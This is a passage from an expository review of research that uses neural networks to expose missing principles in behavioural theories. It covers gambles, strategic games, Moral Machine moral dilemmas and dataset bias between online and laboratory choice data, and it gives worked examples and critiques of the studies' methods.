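If we replace B with another gamble, for which the networks output w = 0.9 and v = 0.9, the same steps give u(−40) = −44, π(0.1) = 0.11 and π(0.9) = 0.89. V(A) rises from 0.1 to about 4.1, even though gamble A hasn't changed, because the model now applies a different mix of theories to it.

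The mixture predicted 84.15% of majority choices, close to the unconstrained network's 84.81%. It had slightly lower squared error and needed less data. The largest and smallest payoffs and the variability of the payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used, while the smallest payoff and the number of losses best predicted the weighting function. The mixture is much easier to understand than the unconstrained network, but w and v still come from neural networks, and their best predictors only roughly describe how they work.

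Peterson and colleagues fitted their theories to people's choices rather than to the network's outputs. They used the network as a benchmark for how well a theory could do and to find where existing theories failed. The mixture is therefore a theory of people, or at least of the participants in choices13k, which differs from laboratory data in ways that *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines. The mixture's similar score doesn't show that it describes the network, but there is some other evidence that the two are alike. When the researchers mapped the problems according to the network's internal activations, the problems for which the mixture used the loss-averse curve formed distinct clusters.

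A mixture could also arise because different people follow different theories. Peterson and colleagues adjusted the model to individual participants and obtained an average squared error of 0.058 on those participants' choices not used in the adjustment, compared with 0.063 for the best formula from prospect theory. This suggests that the mixture describes individuals and not only averages, although its advantage is modest.

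### Giving the theory to the learning algorithm

A rival approach leaves an existing theory unchanged and gives its predictions to a learning algorithm as an extra input. Here the theory is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which came out of a 2015 prediction competition. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* presents that competition as a way to test alternatives to assumptions the field had relied on for decades, chiefly those of prospect theory.

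BEAST simulates 4,000 agents and counts their choices. An agent chooses option A if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the agent's best estimate of an option's expected value, ST is the average of a few outcomes that the agent imagines, and e is random noise. To imagine an outcome, the agent can draw one according to the true probabilities, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether outcomes are gains or losses, or think of the worst one.

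Let A be the sure $50 and B the 60% chance of $100. The first bracket is 50 − 60 = −10. If the agent imagines the gamble's worst outcome, $0, the second bracket is 50 − 0 = 50. The sum is 40, so without noise the agent takes the sure $50. If the agent instead draws one outcome with the true probabilities, it imagines winning $100 in 60% of draws. In those cases the second bracket is 50 − 100 = −50, and the agent gambles. BEAST can therefore produce cautious choices without a curved utility function.

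Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST predicted better than other models when data were scarce, but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data increased. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) combined BEAST with gradient boosting, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The inputs to this hybrid, BEAST-GB, include the payoffs and probabilities, simple comparisons such as the difference in expected value, and BEAST's own prediction. They also include features based on BEAST's assumptions, such as how often one gamble would pay more than the other. BEAST-GB won a 2018 competition whose organisers collected the test data months after announcing it, so nobody could have tuned a model to those data.

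In the preprint of their study, Plonsky and colleagues report an average squared error on choices13k of 0.0084 for BEAST-GB and 0.0113 for the unconstrained network. BEAST-GB reached 0.0111 with only 176 training problems, 2% of the total. They estimate that it captured 96.2% of the predictable variation when trained on the full set, while a retrained version of BEAST that performed about as well as the network captured 88.3%. The network therefore fell short of the noise ceiling, and a theory that matches it, as the mixture does, may still miss about a tenth of the predictable variation.

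Plonsky and colleagues conclude that behavioural theory remains valuable even with large datasets, but their own tests suggest that it contributed fairly little on the full dataset. Removing both BEAST's prediction and the features based on its assumptions raised their model's error from 0.0084 to 0.0092, still well below the network's 0.0113. About three quarters of the model's advantage over the network must therefore have come from something else, such as the boosting algorithm or the simple comparisons between gambles. The theory helps much more clearly when data are scarce. In the 2018 competition, which provided 210 training problems, removing BEAST's prediction alone more than doubled the error.

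A theory can be useful as an input even when its own predictions are poor. On 15 other experiments, BEAST captured only 36% of the predictable variation, compared with 93.8% for the best version of cumulative prospect theory and 94.8% for BEAST-GB. BEAST put the problems in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's choices) but gave too much weight to expected values, an error the algorithm could correct. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the remaining one, it captured 85.3% on average.

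BEAST-GB predicts choices better than it explains them. Its many trees are hard to interpret. BEAST's prediction is an important input, which shows that the prediction contains useful information, but this does not show that people imagine outcomes as BEAST's agents do. Still, the published version reports that BEAST-GB helped improve BEAST itself.

Researchers can also supply a theory through the training data. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) trains a network to imitate a Bayesian model's choices, then trains it further on human data. Changes in the network during the second stage can indicate where people depart from the theory. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) took a similar approach, using 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST, but for lotteries described in words, a language model fine-tuned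 directly on human choices predicted better than the hybrids that used BEAST. A theory made for numerical gambles may not transfer well to decisions described in text.

### Games against another person

In a game, the payoff also depends on another player's choice, so a theory has to describe what people expect others to do. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, generated 2,416 two-player games in which each player had two options. They recruited 4,900 people online, and the 4,673 who completed the experiment played 20 games each, making 93,460 choices in total. Players faced a new opponent in every game and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people approach unfamiliar games rather than how they learn to play them.

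One of the games looked like this, with the player's own points first and the opponent's second:

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game, that pair is B and C. Level-k theories assume more limited reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is choosing at random and slightly prefers B, which yields 24.5 points on average, compared with 23.5 for A. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1 and will therefore choose C, which yields that opponent 11 points on average, compared with 4.5 for D. This gives the level-2 player a much stronger reason to choose B.

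Zhu and colleagues combined this reasoning with risk aversion and a softmax, which game theorists call a quantal response. One softmax parameter, η(self), governs the player's own choices, and another, η(other), can govern the player's beliefs about the opponent. If we ignore risk aversion and set both parameters to 0.1, a level-2 player expects the opponent to choose C with probability 0.66. A is then worth 21.5 and B 27.5, so the player chooses B with probability 0.65. Raising η(self) to 0.3 increases this probability to 0.86 without changing the player's beliefs.

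Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and an unconstrained network gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, but they calculated this score differently from the others, in a way that favored the equilibrium. In their preprint, its squared error was 0.1625, almost twice the 0.0875 of random guessing, presumably because it often predicts that everybody will make the same choice. A level-1 model with a softmax and risk aversion scored 82%, and a level-2 model with separate parameters for self and opponent scored 86%.

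All these models use the same parameters for every game. To find out what the models were missing, Zhu and colleagues replaced parameters with small networks that take in a game's payoffs and output the parameter's value for that game. The formula still turns the parameters into a prediction, so the parameters keep their meaning. With the level of reasoning fixed at 2 and both η parameters varying by game, completeness rose to 96%. Letting the mix of reasoning levels vary too added only one more percentage point. The model can therefore predict choices almost as well as the network without assuming that people reason more deeply in some games than in others.

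The average η was 9.28 for players' own choices and 1.09 for their beliefs about opponents, which implies that people expect others to choose much more erratically than they do themselves. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that variation in players' own noise matters more than variation in their beliefs, but the evidence for this seems weaker. In the preprint, completeness was 94% when only η(self) varied across games, 74% when only η(other) varied, and 86% when both were fixed. A network that outputs the same η(other) for every game would reproduce the fixed model, so a properly trained one shouldn't do much worse than 86%. The lower score probably reflects a training problem or overfitting.

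Zhu and colleagues regressed the learned η(self) on features of the games to describe when people choose more noisily, using a method that drops the less useful features. This gave an index of complexity that anybody can calculate from the payoffs. One of its components measures how much the better option depends on the opponent's choice. In the example, B pays 17 more than A if the opponent chooses C and 15 less if the opponent chooses D. Adding half of each difference and subtracting the gap between the options' averages, which is 1, gives 8.5 + 7.5 − 1 = 15. This component is zero when one option is better whatever the opponent does. The index also rises with the number of steps of reasoning needed to find an equilibrium, and falls when some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs.

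A follow-up experiment used 500 new games and 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, players took longer to choose (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less certain (0.24), and their choices depended less strongly on the difference in expected utility. This supports the idea that some games are harder, but these correlations leave about 95% of the variation in response times and certainty unexplained. In the preprint, the features accounted for only a third of the variation in η(self).

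Some of what the model counts as noise may be generosity rather than confusion. Suppose a player accepts 18 points instead of 20 so that the opponent gets 40 instead of 1. The model assumes that players care only about their own points, so it can represent this choice only as a mistake or as an unusual belief about the opponent. The feature with the largest weight in the preprint's index was the player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's. If many people are generous when they stand to win more than their opponents, the learned η(self) will be lower in those games, even if the games are easy to understand. Adding the opponent's payoff to the player's utility and refitting the model would show how much of the apparent noise remains.

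## How did a network expose missing principles in a model of moral judgment?

The Moral Machine was an online game in which players decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Agrawal and colleagues studied 15,226,477 of these decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a girl, an old woman and a dog, who are crossing illegally. If it swerves, it kills a baby, a woman and another dog, who are crossing legally.

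Moral philosophy offers many principles for such cases, but few formulas and no measure of how much weight people give each principle when two conflict. Trying every possible rule would not work either, because the basic facts of a dilemma alone yield more than 11,000 three-way combinations. Agrawal and colleagues therefore started with a simple theory and used a network to find where it was wrong.

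The theory gives each side of the road a value:

v(side) = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side (there are 20 types, including girls, female doctors, criminals and cats), and uᵢ is the utility of saving one of them. The second sum covers moral principles. If principle m applies to the side, fₘ is 1 and the side's value changes by λₘ. The starting theory had two principles, one penalizing a side if saving it requires the car to swerve and the other if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. A softmax turns the two sides' values into probabilities. The starting theory had 22 parameters.

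The network received the same facts, encoded as 42 numbers: the 20 character counts for each side, the position of the car and the crossing signal. It had more than 3,000 parameters and was not required to add the characters' values together or to give a girl the same value on both sides. Agrawal and colleagues trained both models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest. The theory correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions and the network 76.8%. The average gap was small, but the theory was badly wrong about particular kinds of dilemma.

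### Why compare the theory with a network instead of the data?

Scientific regret minimization finds those dilemmas by ranking dilemmas by the smoothed residual, the gap between the theory's prediction and the network's. The aim is to study only the errors that a better model could have avoided. A more obvious ranking would use the raw residual, the gap between the theory's prediction and the proportion of people who made each choice. But when there are very many dilemmas, some will have extreme results by chance, and these will rise to the top of that list.

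Let f be the true proportion of people who would choose to save the left side in a given dilemma, g the theory's prediction and y the observed proportion. The observed proportion equals f plus noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². The raw residual y − g is then the true gap f − g plus the noise. When we square it and average over dilemmas, the product of the gap and the noise vanishes, because the noise is unrelated to the theory's error:

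E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

If h is the network's prediction, the smoothed residual h − g is the true gap plus the network's own error, h − f. Squaring and averaging gives:

E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²]

The network's squared error has replaced the noise variance, and there is a new cross term, which is zero if the network's errors are unrelated to the theory's.

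Suppose 100 people answer a dilemma and the true proportion is 75%. The typical sampling error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.043, so a network with a typical, independent error of 0.03 estimates the true proportion better than the data do. With 2,500 answers, the sampling error falls to about 0.009 and the data are better. The network and the data are equally accurate at about 208 answers.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residuals are the better guide whenever the last two terms add up to less than σ². This condition is too easy to meet. If the true proportion is 0.75 and both the theory and the network predict 0.65, the true squared gap is 0.01, the cross term is −0.02 and the network's squared error is 0.01. The last two terms add up to −0.01, which satisfies the condition, but the smoothed residual is zero and so doesn't reveal the theory's error. It would be safer to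 require that the network's own squared error is below σ² and that its errors are not closely related to the theory's.

Nobody can observe f, so the researchers trusted the network once it predicted decisions better than the theory did. Better predictions are a reasonable sign that the network has learned something the theory lacks, but they don't make the network more accurate than thousands of answers to the same dilemma. In one dilemma between old and young pedestrians, 52.3% of 5,758 people chose to kill the group on the left. The theory predicted 63.5% and the network 40.3%. Unless something other than chance distorted the answers, the theory was wrong by about 11 percentage points, but comparing it with the network made the error look like 23.

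### The largest errors

The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers looked up 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. The data for this dilemma were almost certainly wrong, so revising the theory to fit them would have made it worse.

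But chance can't explain this result. If the network's prediction of 16.8% were right, the observed figure would be more than 50 standard errors from it. In another dilemma, all 1,124 answers are the same, although the network predicted a fairly even split. Automated players are one possible cause, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots before using the Moral Machine data. The derivation assumes that noise averages zero, so it doesn't cover this kind of contamination. The network still helped because it had learned from many similar dilemmas with normal answers.

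For the second-largest residual, the theory was wrong, but the observed figure exaggerated its error. An old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally in front of the car, and a dog and a cat were crossing legally on the other side. The theory predicted that 59.1% of people would kill the women. The observed figure was 5.1%, but in 12 similar dilemmas it ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%, and the network predicted 25.8%. For the next three dilemmas on the list, the network's predictions were within 8 percentage points of the data, so the raw residuals were of some use.

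The largest smoothed residuals had a clearer pattern. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), used about 12.5 million decisions and described some of the dilemmas. The table shows the proportion of people who saved the first group, along with the two predictions.

| First group | Second group | Car heading for | People | Theory | Network |
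|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | First group | 0.779 | 0.411 | 0.797 |
| Old woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | First group | 0.670 | 0.306 | 0.622 |
| Old man, crossing legally | Boy, crossing illegally | Second group | 0.350 | 0.647 | 0.341 |
| Man, no signal | Boy, no signal | First group | 0.113 | 0.417 | 0.097 |

In the top two rows, both penalties count against the woman. Suppose her utility is 0.8 higher than the cat's and each penalty is 0.6 (invented figures). Her side's value is then 0.4 lower, and the softmax gives her a 0.40 chance of being saved, close to the theory's actual prediction. Raising every human's utility by 1.7 would increase this to 0.79, but it would also make the theory greatly overestimate the chance that people will save three pedestrians rather than two. A bonus of 1.7 that applies only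 when one side is all human and the other all animal would raise the woman's chance without causing that overestimate. The researchers added a principle of this kind and another that favours the young when the two sides differ in age.

### Four rounds of revision

The game's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas: humans against animals, old against young, male against female, fat against fit, high against low status, and more against fewer lives. Agrawal and colleagues added all six in the first round. Players' choices depended on these contrasts, which is informative because the players had not been told about them. But anyone who had read about the game's design could have proposed the same six principles without a network.

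Later rounds went beyond the design. The second round added contrasts such as pregnant women or doctors against other humans, and divided age into finer categories. The third and fourth rounds let each contrast interact with the crossing signal and the position of the car, so that the theory could, for example, give humans a different weight when they were crossing illegally in the car's path.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
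|---|---|---|
| Principles only | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Character utilities only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Starting theory (both) | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way interactions | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way interactions | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks decisions. It is the probability that the model gives "left" a higher probability in a randomly chosen decision where the player saved the left group than in a randomly chosen decision where the player saved the right group. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

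By the fourth round, the theory matched the network's accuracy and almost matched its AUC. Their predictions still differed on particular dilemmas. For one dilemma with 175 answers, the theory predicted 56.0% and the network predicted 28.3%, while the observed figure was 26.9%.

An automatic search did worse than the theory did after a single round. The researchers gave a statistical procedure the starting theory's inputs and their combinations, and it repeatedly discarded those whose effect might be zero. It ended with 181 features, an accuracy of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.819. The procedure could combine at most three facts at a time, but deciding whether a dilemma sets humans against animals requires checking every character on both sides.

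Many of the 211 weights in the published list are hard to interpret individually, so the researchers' description of the final theory as entirely interpretable seems too generous. A dog has a utility of 0.333, almost the same as a man's 0.339 and higher than an old woman's 0.264, because the preference for humans is now mostly in the contrast between humans and animals. The weight of that contrast, 1.034, is the difference, apart from rounding, between two other weights on the list, 0.828 for humans in the car's path and −0.207 for animals in it. The same relationship holds for the other contrasts, which suggests that the features overlap. If they do, different sets of weights would give identical predictions, and no single weight would measure the strength of a principle.

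Describing a network one character at a time runs into a similar problem. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer on Moral Machine decisions, reaching an accuracy of 77.1%, and estimated how much each character's presence changes the probability that the network saves a group. A pregnant woman raised it by 0.12 and a criminal lowered it by 0.10. An old woman lowered it by 0.06, slightly more than a cat did (0.05). Yet two thirds of people saved the old woman rather than the cat in the dilemma above, even though she was crossing illegally. Averaging over random mixtures of characters can hide a rule that applies only when humans face animals.

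It is also unclear whether the theory was complete once it matched this network. A lookup table that gives the majority's answer to every dilemma scores 0.804, but Agrawal and colleagues calculated this figure on the same answers that filled the table, so the real noise ceiling must be lower. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a newer network on almost the same decisions and reported an accuracy of 0.789 and an AUC of 0.850. They divided the data differently, and if some dilemmas were in both the training and the test set, that may account for part of the gain. If the rest is real, the older network also missed something, and a completeness score based on it would overstate how complete the final theory is.

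### Testing the discoveries on new people

A search through millions of decisions can turn up patterns that don't recur in new data, so the researchers ran preregistered experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. They recruited 2,086 people online and showed each person 28 dilemmas, 14 of which were relevant to the predictions.

The first pattern concerned criminals. Adding the principle of saving humans over animals had improved the theory overall but made it worse when the only humans were criminals, so the researchers had added an exception. In the experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant.

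Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanisation and suggest that people exclude criminals from the protection they give to other humans. The experiment can't establish that, because people would also save criminals less often if they placed a lower value on them. Comparing criminals with other humans as well as with dogs would help. If people exclude criminals from a specifically human protection, being a criminal should reduce someone's chance of being saved more when the alternative is a dog than when it is another person. The participants still preferred the criminal to the dog, saving the criminal 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 37% to 56% in the same dilemmas in the Moral Machine. The difference between criminals and others therefore carried over to new people, but the overall rate of saving criminals didn't.

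The second experiment was about children's responsibility. A choice between a child and an old adult should be equivalent to the same choice with another adult added to each side, since the added utilities cancel out. The Moral Machine data fitted this only when the child was crossing legally. People saved a boy crossing illegally in the car's path 64% of the time when he was alone and 52% when an adult was with him. The researchers suggest that people excuse children for breaking a rule but don't excuse the adults who accompany them.

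They predicted a significant difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and no significant difference in the other eight. They were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. The unexpected difference, for boys crossing legally, weakens the case because it was 6 percentage points, about as large as the predicted ones. A more basic problem is that, in the supplementary table, people saved the illegally crossing child more often when an adult was present (71% against 64% for the boy in the car's path), the reverse of what the main text describes. The column labels may be swapped, but the count of significant results doesn't show whether they are, because the test ignores the direction of a difference.

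The third experiment examined dilemmas with no crossing signal. The researchers expected people to save a woman or an athlete in the car's path at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing, but to save a man or a large person less often than that. All eight predictions were correct. Without a signal, people saved the man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25% across legal and illegal crossing. They saved the woman 55% of the time, compared with an average of 50%. The researchers suggest that people interpret an ambiguous situation in favour of those they already want to save.

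The softmax could produce much of this pattern without any such bias. Suppose that crossing legally raises the log odds of being saved by 1.7 for everyone, and crossing illegally lowers them by the same amount. The man's rate would go from 14% to 47% if he crossed legally and 3% if he crossed illegally, an average of 25%. The woman's would go from 55% to 87% and 18%, an average of 53%. The man appears to lose the benefit of the doubt only because probabilities are compressed near zero. Comparing log odds instead of percentages would be a fairer test, and the effect would probably remain in some of the Moral Machine data. People saved an old man in the car's path over a boy 7% of the time both when there was no signal and when he was crossing illegally, but 28% of the time when he was crossing legally. An equal shift in both directions can't reproduce that.

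### What the comparison can miss

The network only identifies dilemmas, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because a person can reject a feature that makes no psychological sense. But people tend to see the patterns they expect, and a name like "dehumanisation" can imply more than the residuals support. Some researchers have since tried to automate the search for common features, as in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025).

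Errors that the network shares with the theory are harder to deal with. In one dilemma, 28.8% of 1,113 people chose to kill the group on the left, while the final theory predicted 76.3% and the network 68.0%. This dilemma had one of the largest raw residuals in three successive rounds, but its smoothed residual in the last round was only 8 percentage points, too small to attract attention. The data may be faulty, like those for the 649 people, or both models may be missing a principle. Looking up similar dilemmas would help to decide which, so it seems wise to keep checking the largest raw residuals even after the network becomes the main guide.

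The dilemmas are very artificial, since players know for certain who will die and can see at a glance who is a doctor or a criminal. The three experiments used the game's own design tool, so they show that some patterns recur when new people look at the same kind of picture, but they provide no evidence about real traffic. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares text surveys with virtual reality, notes that studies of such forced choices are not meant as a blueprint for self-driving cars.

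### Interpretable models of moral choice for AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to use models of people's moral choices to guide automated decisions, which makes a missing principle a practical problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 moral features to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries, then treats each country as a voter on what a system should do. These models have no terms for contrasts between the two sides, so a country's vote can only roughly reflect any principle its people follow that depends on such a contrast.

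Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to make such models resemble how people decide. Their examples involve choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they took several decision rules from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which interviewed 20 people about such choices. Some of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear model can't represent this, because it treats the step from no dependents to one the same as the step from one to two.

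In their model, a person first edits each feature and then adds up the results. A learned curve hᵢ describes the editing of feature i, and the probability of choosing patient x over patient y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ[hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)]))

If somebody only cares whether a patient has any dependents, the curve jumps between zero and one dependent and is flat afterwards. The researchers derive this structure from a few axioms, which also allow other S-shaped functions in the last step. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. The probability of choosing x over z must follow from the probabilities for x over y and y over z. Changes to different features must combine without interacting, though a more flexible version lets one feature determine which curve applies to the others. A technical condition also requires every probability between 0 and 1 to occur in some comparison.

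A separate model was fitted to each of 55 people from two earlier studies. On choices not used for fitting, average accuracy was 0.90 in both studies, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for ordinary logistic regression, so the curves added almost nothing to prediction. The curves did suggest a more detailed account of some individuals. For one participant, whether a patient had any dependents mattered far more than the exact number, and the years of life gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents. This participant's model had an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression.

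The best evidence that the curves can recover a decision process comes from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules. One simulated person gave patients a point for having dependents and another for having waited more than six years, and the learned curves reproduced both thresholds. No such check exists for real people. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the axioms, so the model may describe how somebody would ideally like to decide rather than how they actually decide.

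The second axiom also rules out the main principle that the network exposed in the Moral Machine data. Suppose two women are worth 0.5 more than a woman and a dog, who are worth 0.5 more than two dogs. Under the formula, the two women must then be worth exactly 1 more than the two dogs. A bonus that applies only when one side is all human and the other all animal breaks this rule, because it affects only that last comparison. Perhaps choices between kidney patients involve no principles like this, but researchers can't test that with a model that excludes them in advance. They could instead fit an unconstrained network to the same choices and examine the smoothed residuals, although a few hundred answers per person would probably be too little data.

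People's answers also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people the same kidney dilemmas repeatedly over at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time. A network trained on all the sessions together would average over such changes, and researchers who treated the remaining variation as noise could miss a real change of mind.

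*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) identifies a limitation that more data of the same kind would not remove. Somebody might want a self-driving car to avoid harming one group disproportionately across all its accidents. Whom the car should spare in one accident then depends on whom it spares in the others, so an answer to a single dilemma can't express this preference. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from separate pairwise choices. A network trained on those choices couldn't learn these priorities, so comparing a theory with the network would never reveal that the theory lacked them.

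## Does the explanation describe people or the dataset?

Peterson and colleagues tested the mixture of theories on gambles that were not in its training data, but nearly all the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A model can pass such a test by learning patterns that hold only for those workers. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) therefore compared choices13k with CPC15, the laboratory data from the 2015 prediction competition.

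CPC15 contains the choices of 446 students at two Israeli universities on 150 problems. Each experiment had at least 125 participants, whereas choices13k averages 16 people per problem. The students received a show-up fee and the full result of one randomly selected choice, about 45 shekels (roughly $12) in total. The online workers in choices13k received $0.75 plus a tenth of their winnings from one choice.

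### Training a network on 150 problems

A network can't learn much from so few problems alone. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, solved this by training it on a theory first. They generated about 100,000 new problems like those in CPC15, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions. They then trained it further on the human choices, changing its weights only slightly at each step so that it kept what it had learned from BEAST unless the data contradicted it. They call the result of the first stage a cognitive model prior because it serves as the network's starting assumption about how people choose.

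On the CPC15 test problems, an ordinary network had an average squared error of 7.39 (all errors in this section are multiplied by 100). BEAST had an error of 0.99, and the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.53. Starting from BEAST matters much less when data are plentiful. With 1% of the choices13k training data, it reduced the error from 3.9 to 1.6, but with all of the data the errors were 0.947 without it and 0.945 with it.

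### Testing on the other dataset

Transfer testing means training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Thomas and colleagues did this in both directions, and also used problems from the 2018 competition, which new students at the same two universities had answered. The table shows some of the errors.

| Model | Training choices | 2015 laboratory test | 2018 laboratory test | Online test |
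|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Network with prior | Laboratory | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Network with prior | Online | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Network without prior | Online | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The laboratory network's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was about 7 percentage points on its own test set and 17 on the online one. Unfamiliar problems don't seem to be the main reason for the difference, because the network did almost as well on the 2018 laboratory problems as on the 2015 ones. The online proportions are noisy because few people answered each problem, but this noise explains only part of the error. Another network's average squared error (times 100) on the same online test was 1.00, so sampling noise can account for at most about 1.00 of the laboratory network's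 2.77.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the datasets have dataset bias, meaning that each contains regularities that come from how researchers collected the data and from whom, and that don't hold in the other. An interpretable theory doesn't prevent this problem. BEAST's parameters came from the laboratory data, and its error on the online data was nearly as large as the network's.

The common view that theories generalise better than networks and other flexible methods seems to hold when the problems change, but not when the problems stay the same and people respond to them differently. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They predicted the sure amount that people consider as good as a given lottery, training each model on some groups of participants and testing it on others. They then divided each model's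 error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest. But when they used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. The similar failures of BEAST and the laboratory network therefore suggest that CPC15 and choices13k differ mostly in how people respond to the same problems.

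### What the networks disagree about

Few problems appear in both datasets, so researchers can't directly compare how students and online workers answered the same questions. Thomas and colleagues instead used the laboratory network and the online network without the prior to predict people's choices on every problem in choices13k, then looked for features of the problems that explained the differences between the two networks' predictions.

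The gambles' basic features, such as payoffs and probabilities, explained only 12% of the variation in these differences. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%. The basic features explained little partly because the researchers used linear regression, which can't multiply payoffs by probabilities to get expected values. The most informative features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one was much better, the online network's predictions were closer to 50% than the laboratory network's.

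One of these features was stochastic dominance. Gamble A stochastically dominates gamble B if, for every amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. Dominance is obvious when A's worst payoff beats B's best, but it can be less obvious, as in an example from Thomas and colleagues in which A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85.

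| Chance of winning at least | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $14 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $96 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A is never worse than B and sometimes better, so it dominates B. This is easy to miss because two of B's three prizes are large. Dominance helps diagnose mistakes because anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. If a third of participants choose B, a different utility curve can't explain their choice.

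In CPC15, the proportion of people choosing the dominating gamble was between 0.84 and 1.00 in 95% of cases. In choices13k, which was collected online, it was between 0.62 and 0.97. Chance widens the choices13k range because that dataset has fewer people per problem, but it should also push some of the proportions up to 1.00. The network trained on choices13k had learned this difference and never made extreme predictions.

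However, dominance explains only a small part of the disagreement. It occurs in 16% of the choices13k problems, and its correlation with the difference between the networks' predictions was 0.355, so it explained about 13% of the variation. The difference in expected value explained about 42% by itself. Dominance is better seen as a clue to why the online choices were less extreme in general.

### Why a standard attribution method did not help

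Thomas and colleagues also tried SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a popular method for explaining networks. It divides each prediction into contributions from the network's inputs, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. The researchers applied it to the difference between the two networks' predictions. The largest contributions came from the six numbers that give the main payoffs and probabilities, which is unsurprising and doesn't explain how the predictions differ.

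They then tested whether a linear formula could reconstruct the more informative features from the SHAP values. It recovered between 14% and 54% of the variation in the psychological features, so the values contained some relevant information. But a researcher who had only these values would probably not have thought of dominance, because SHAP assigns credit to individual inputs and dominance is a relationship between all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles.

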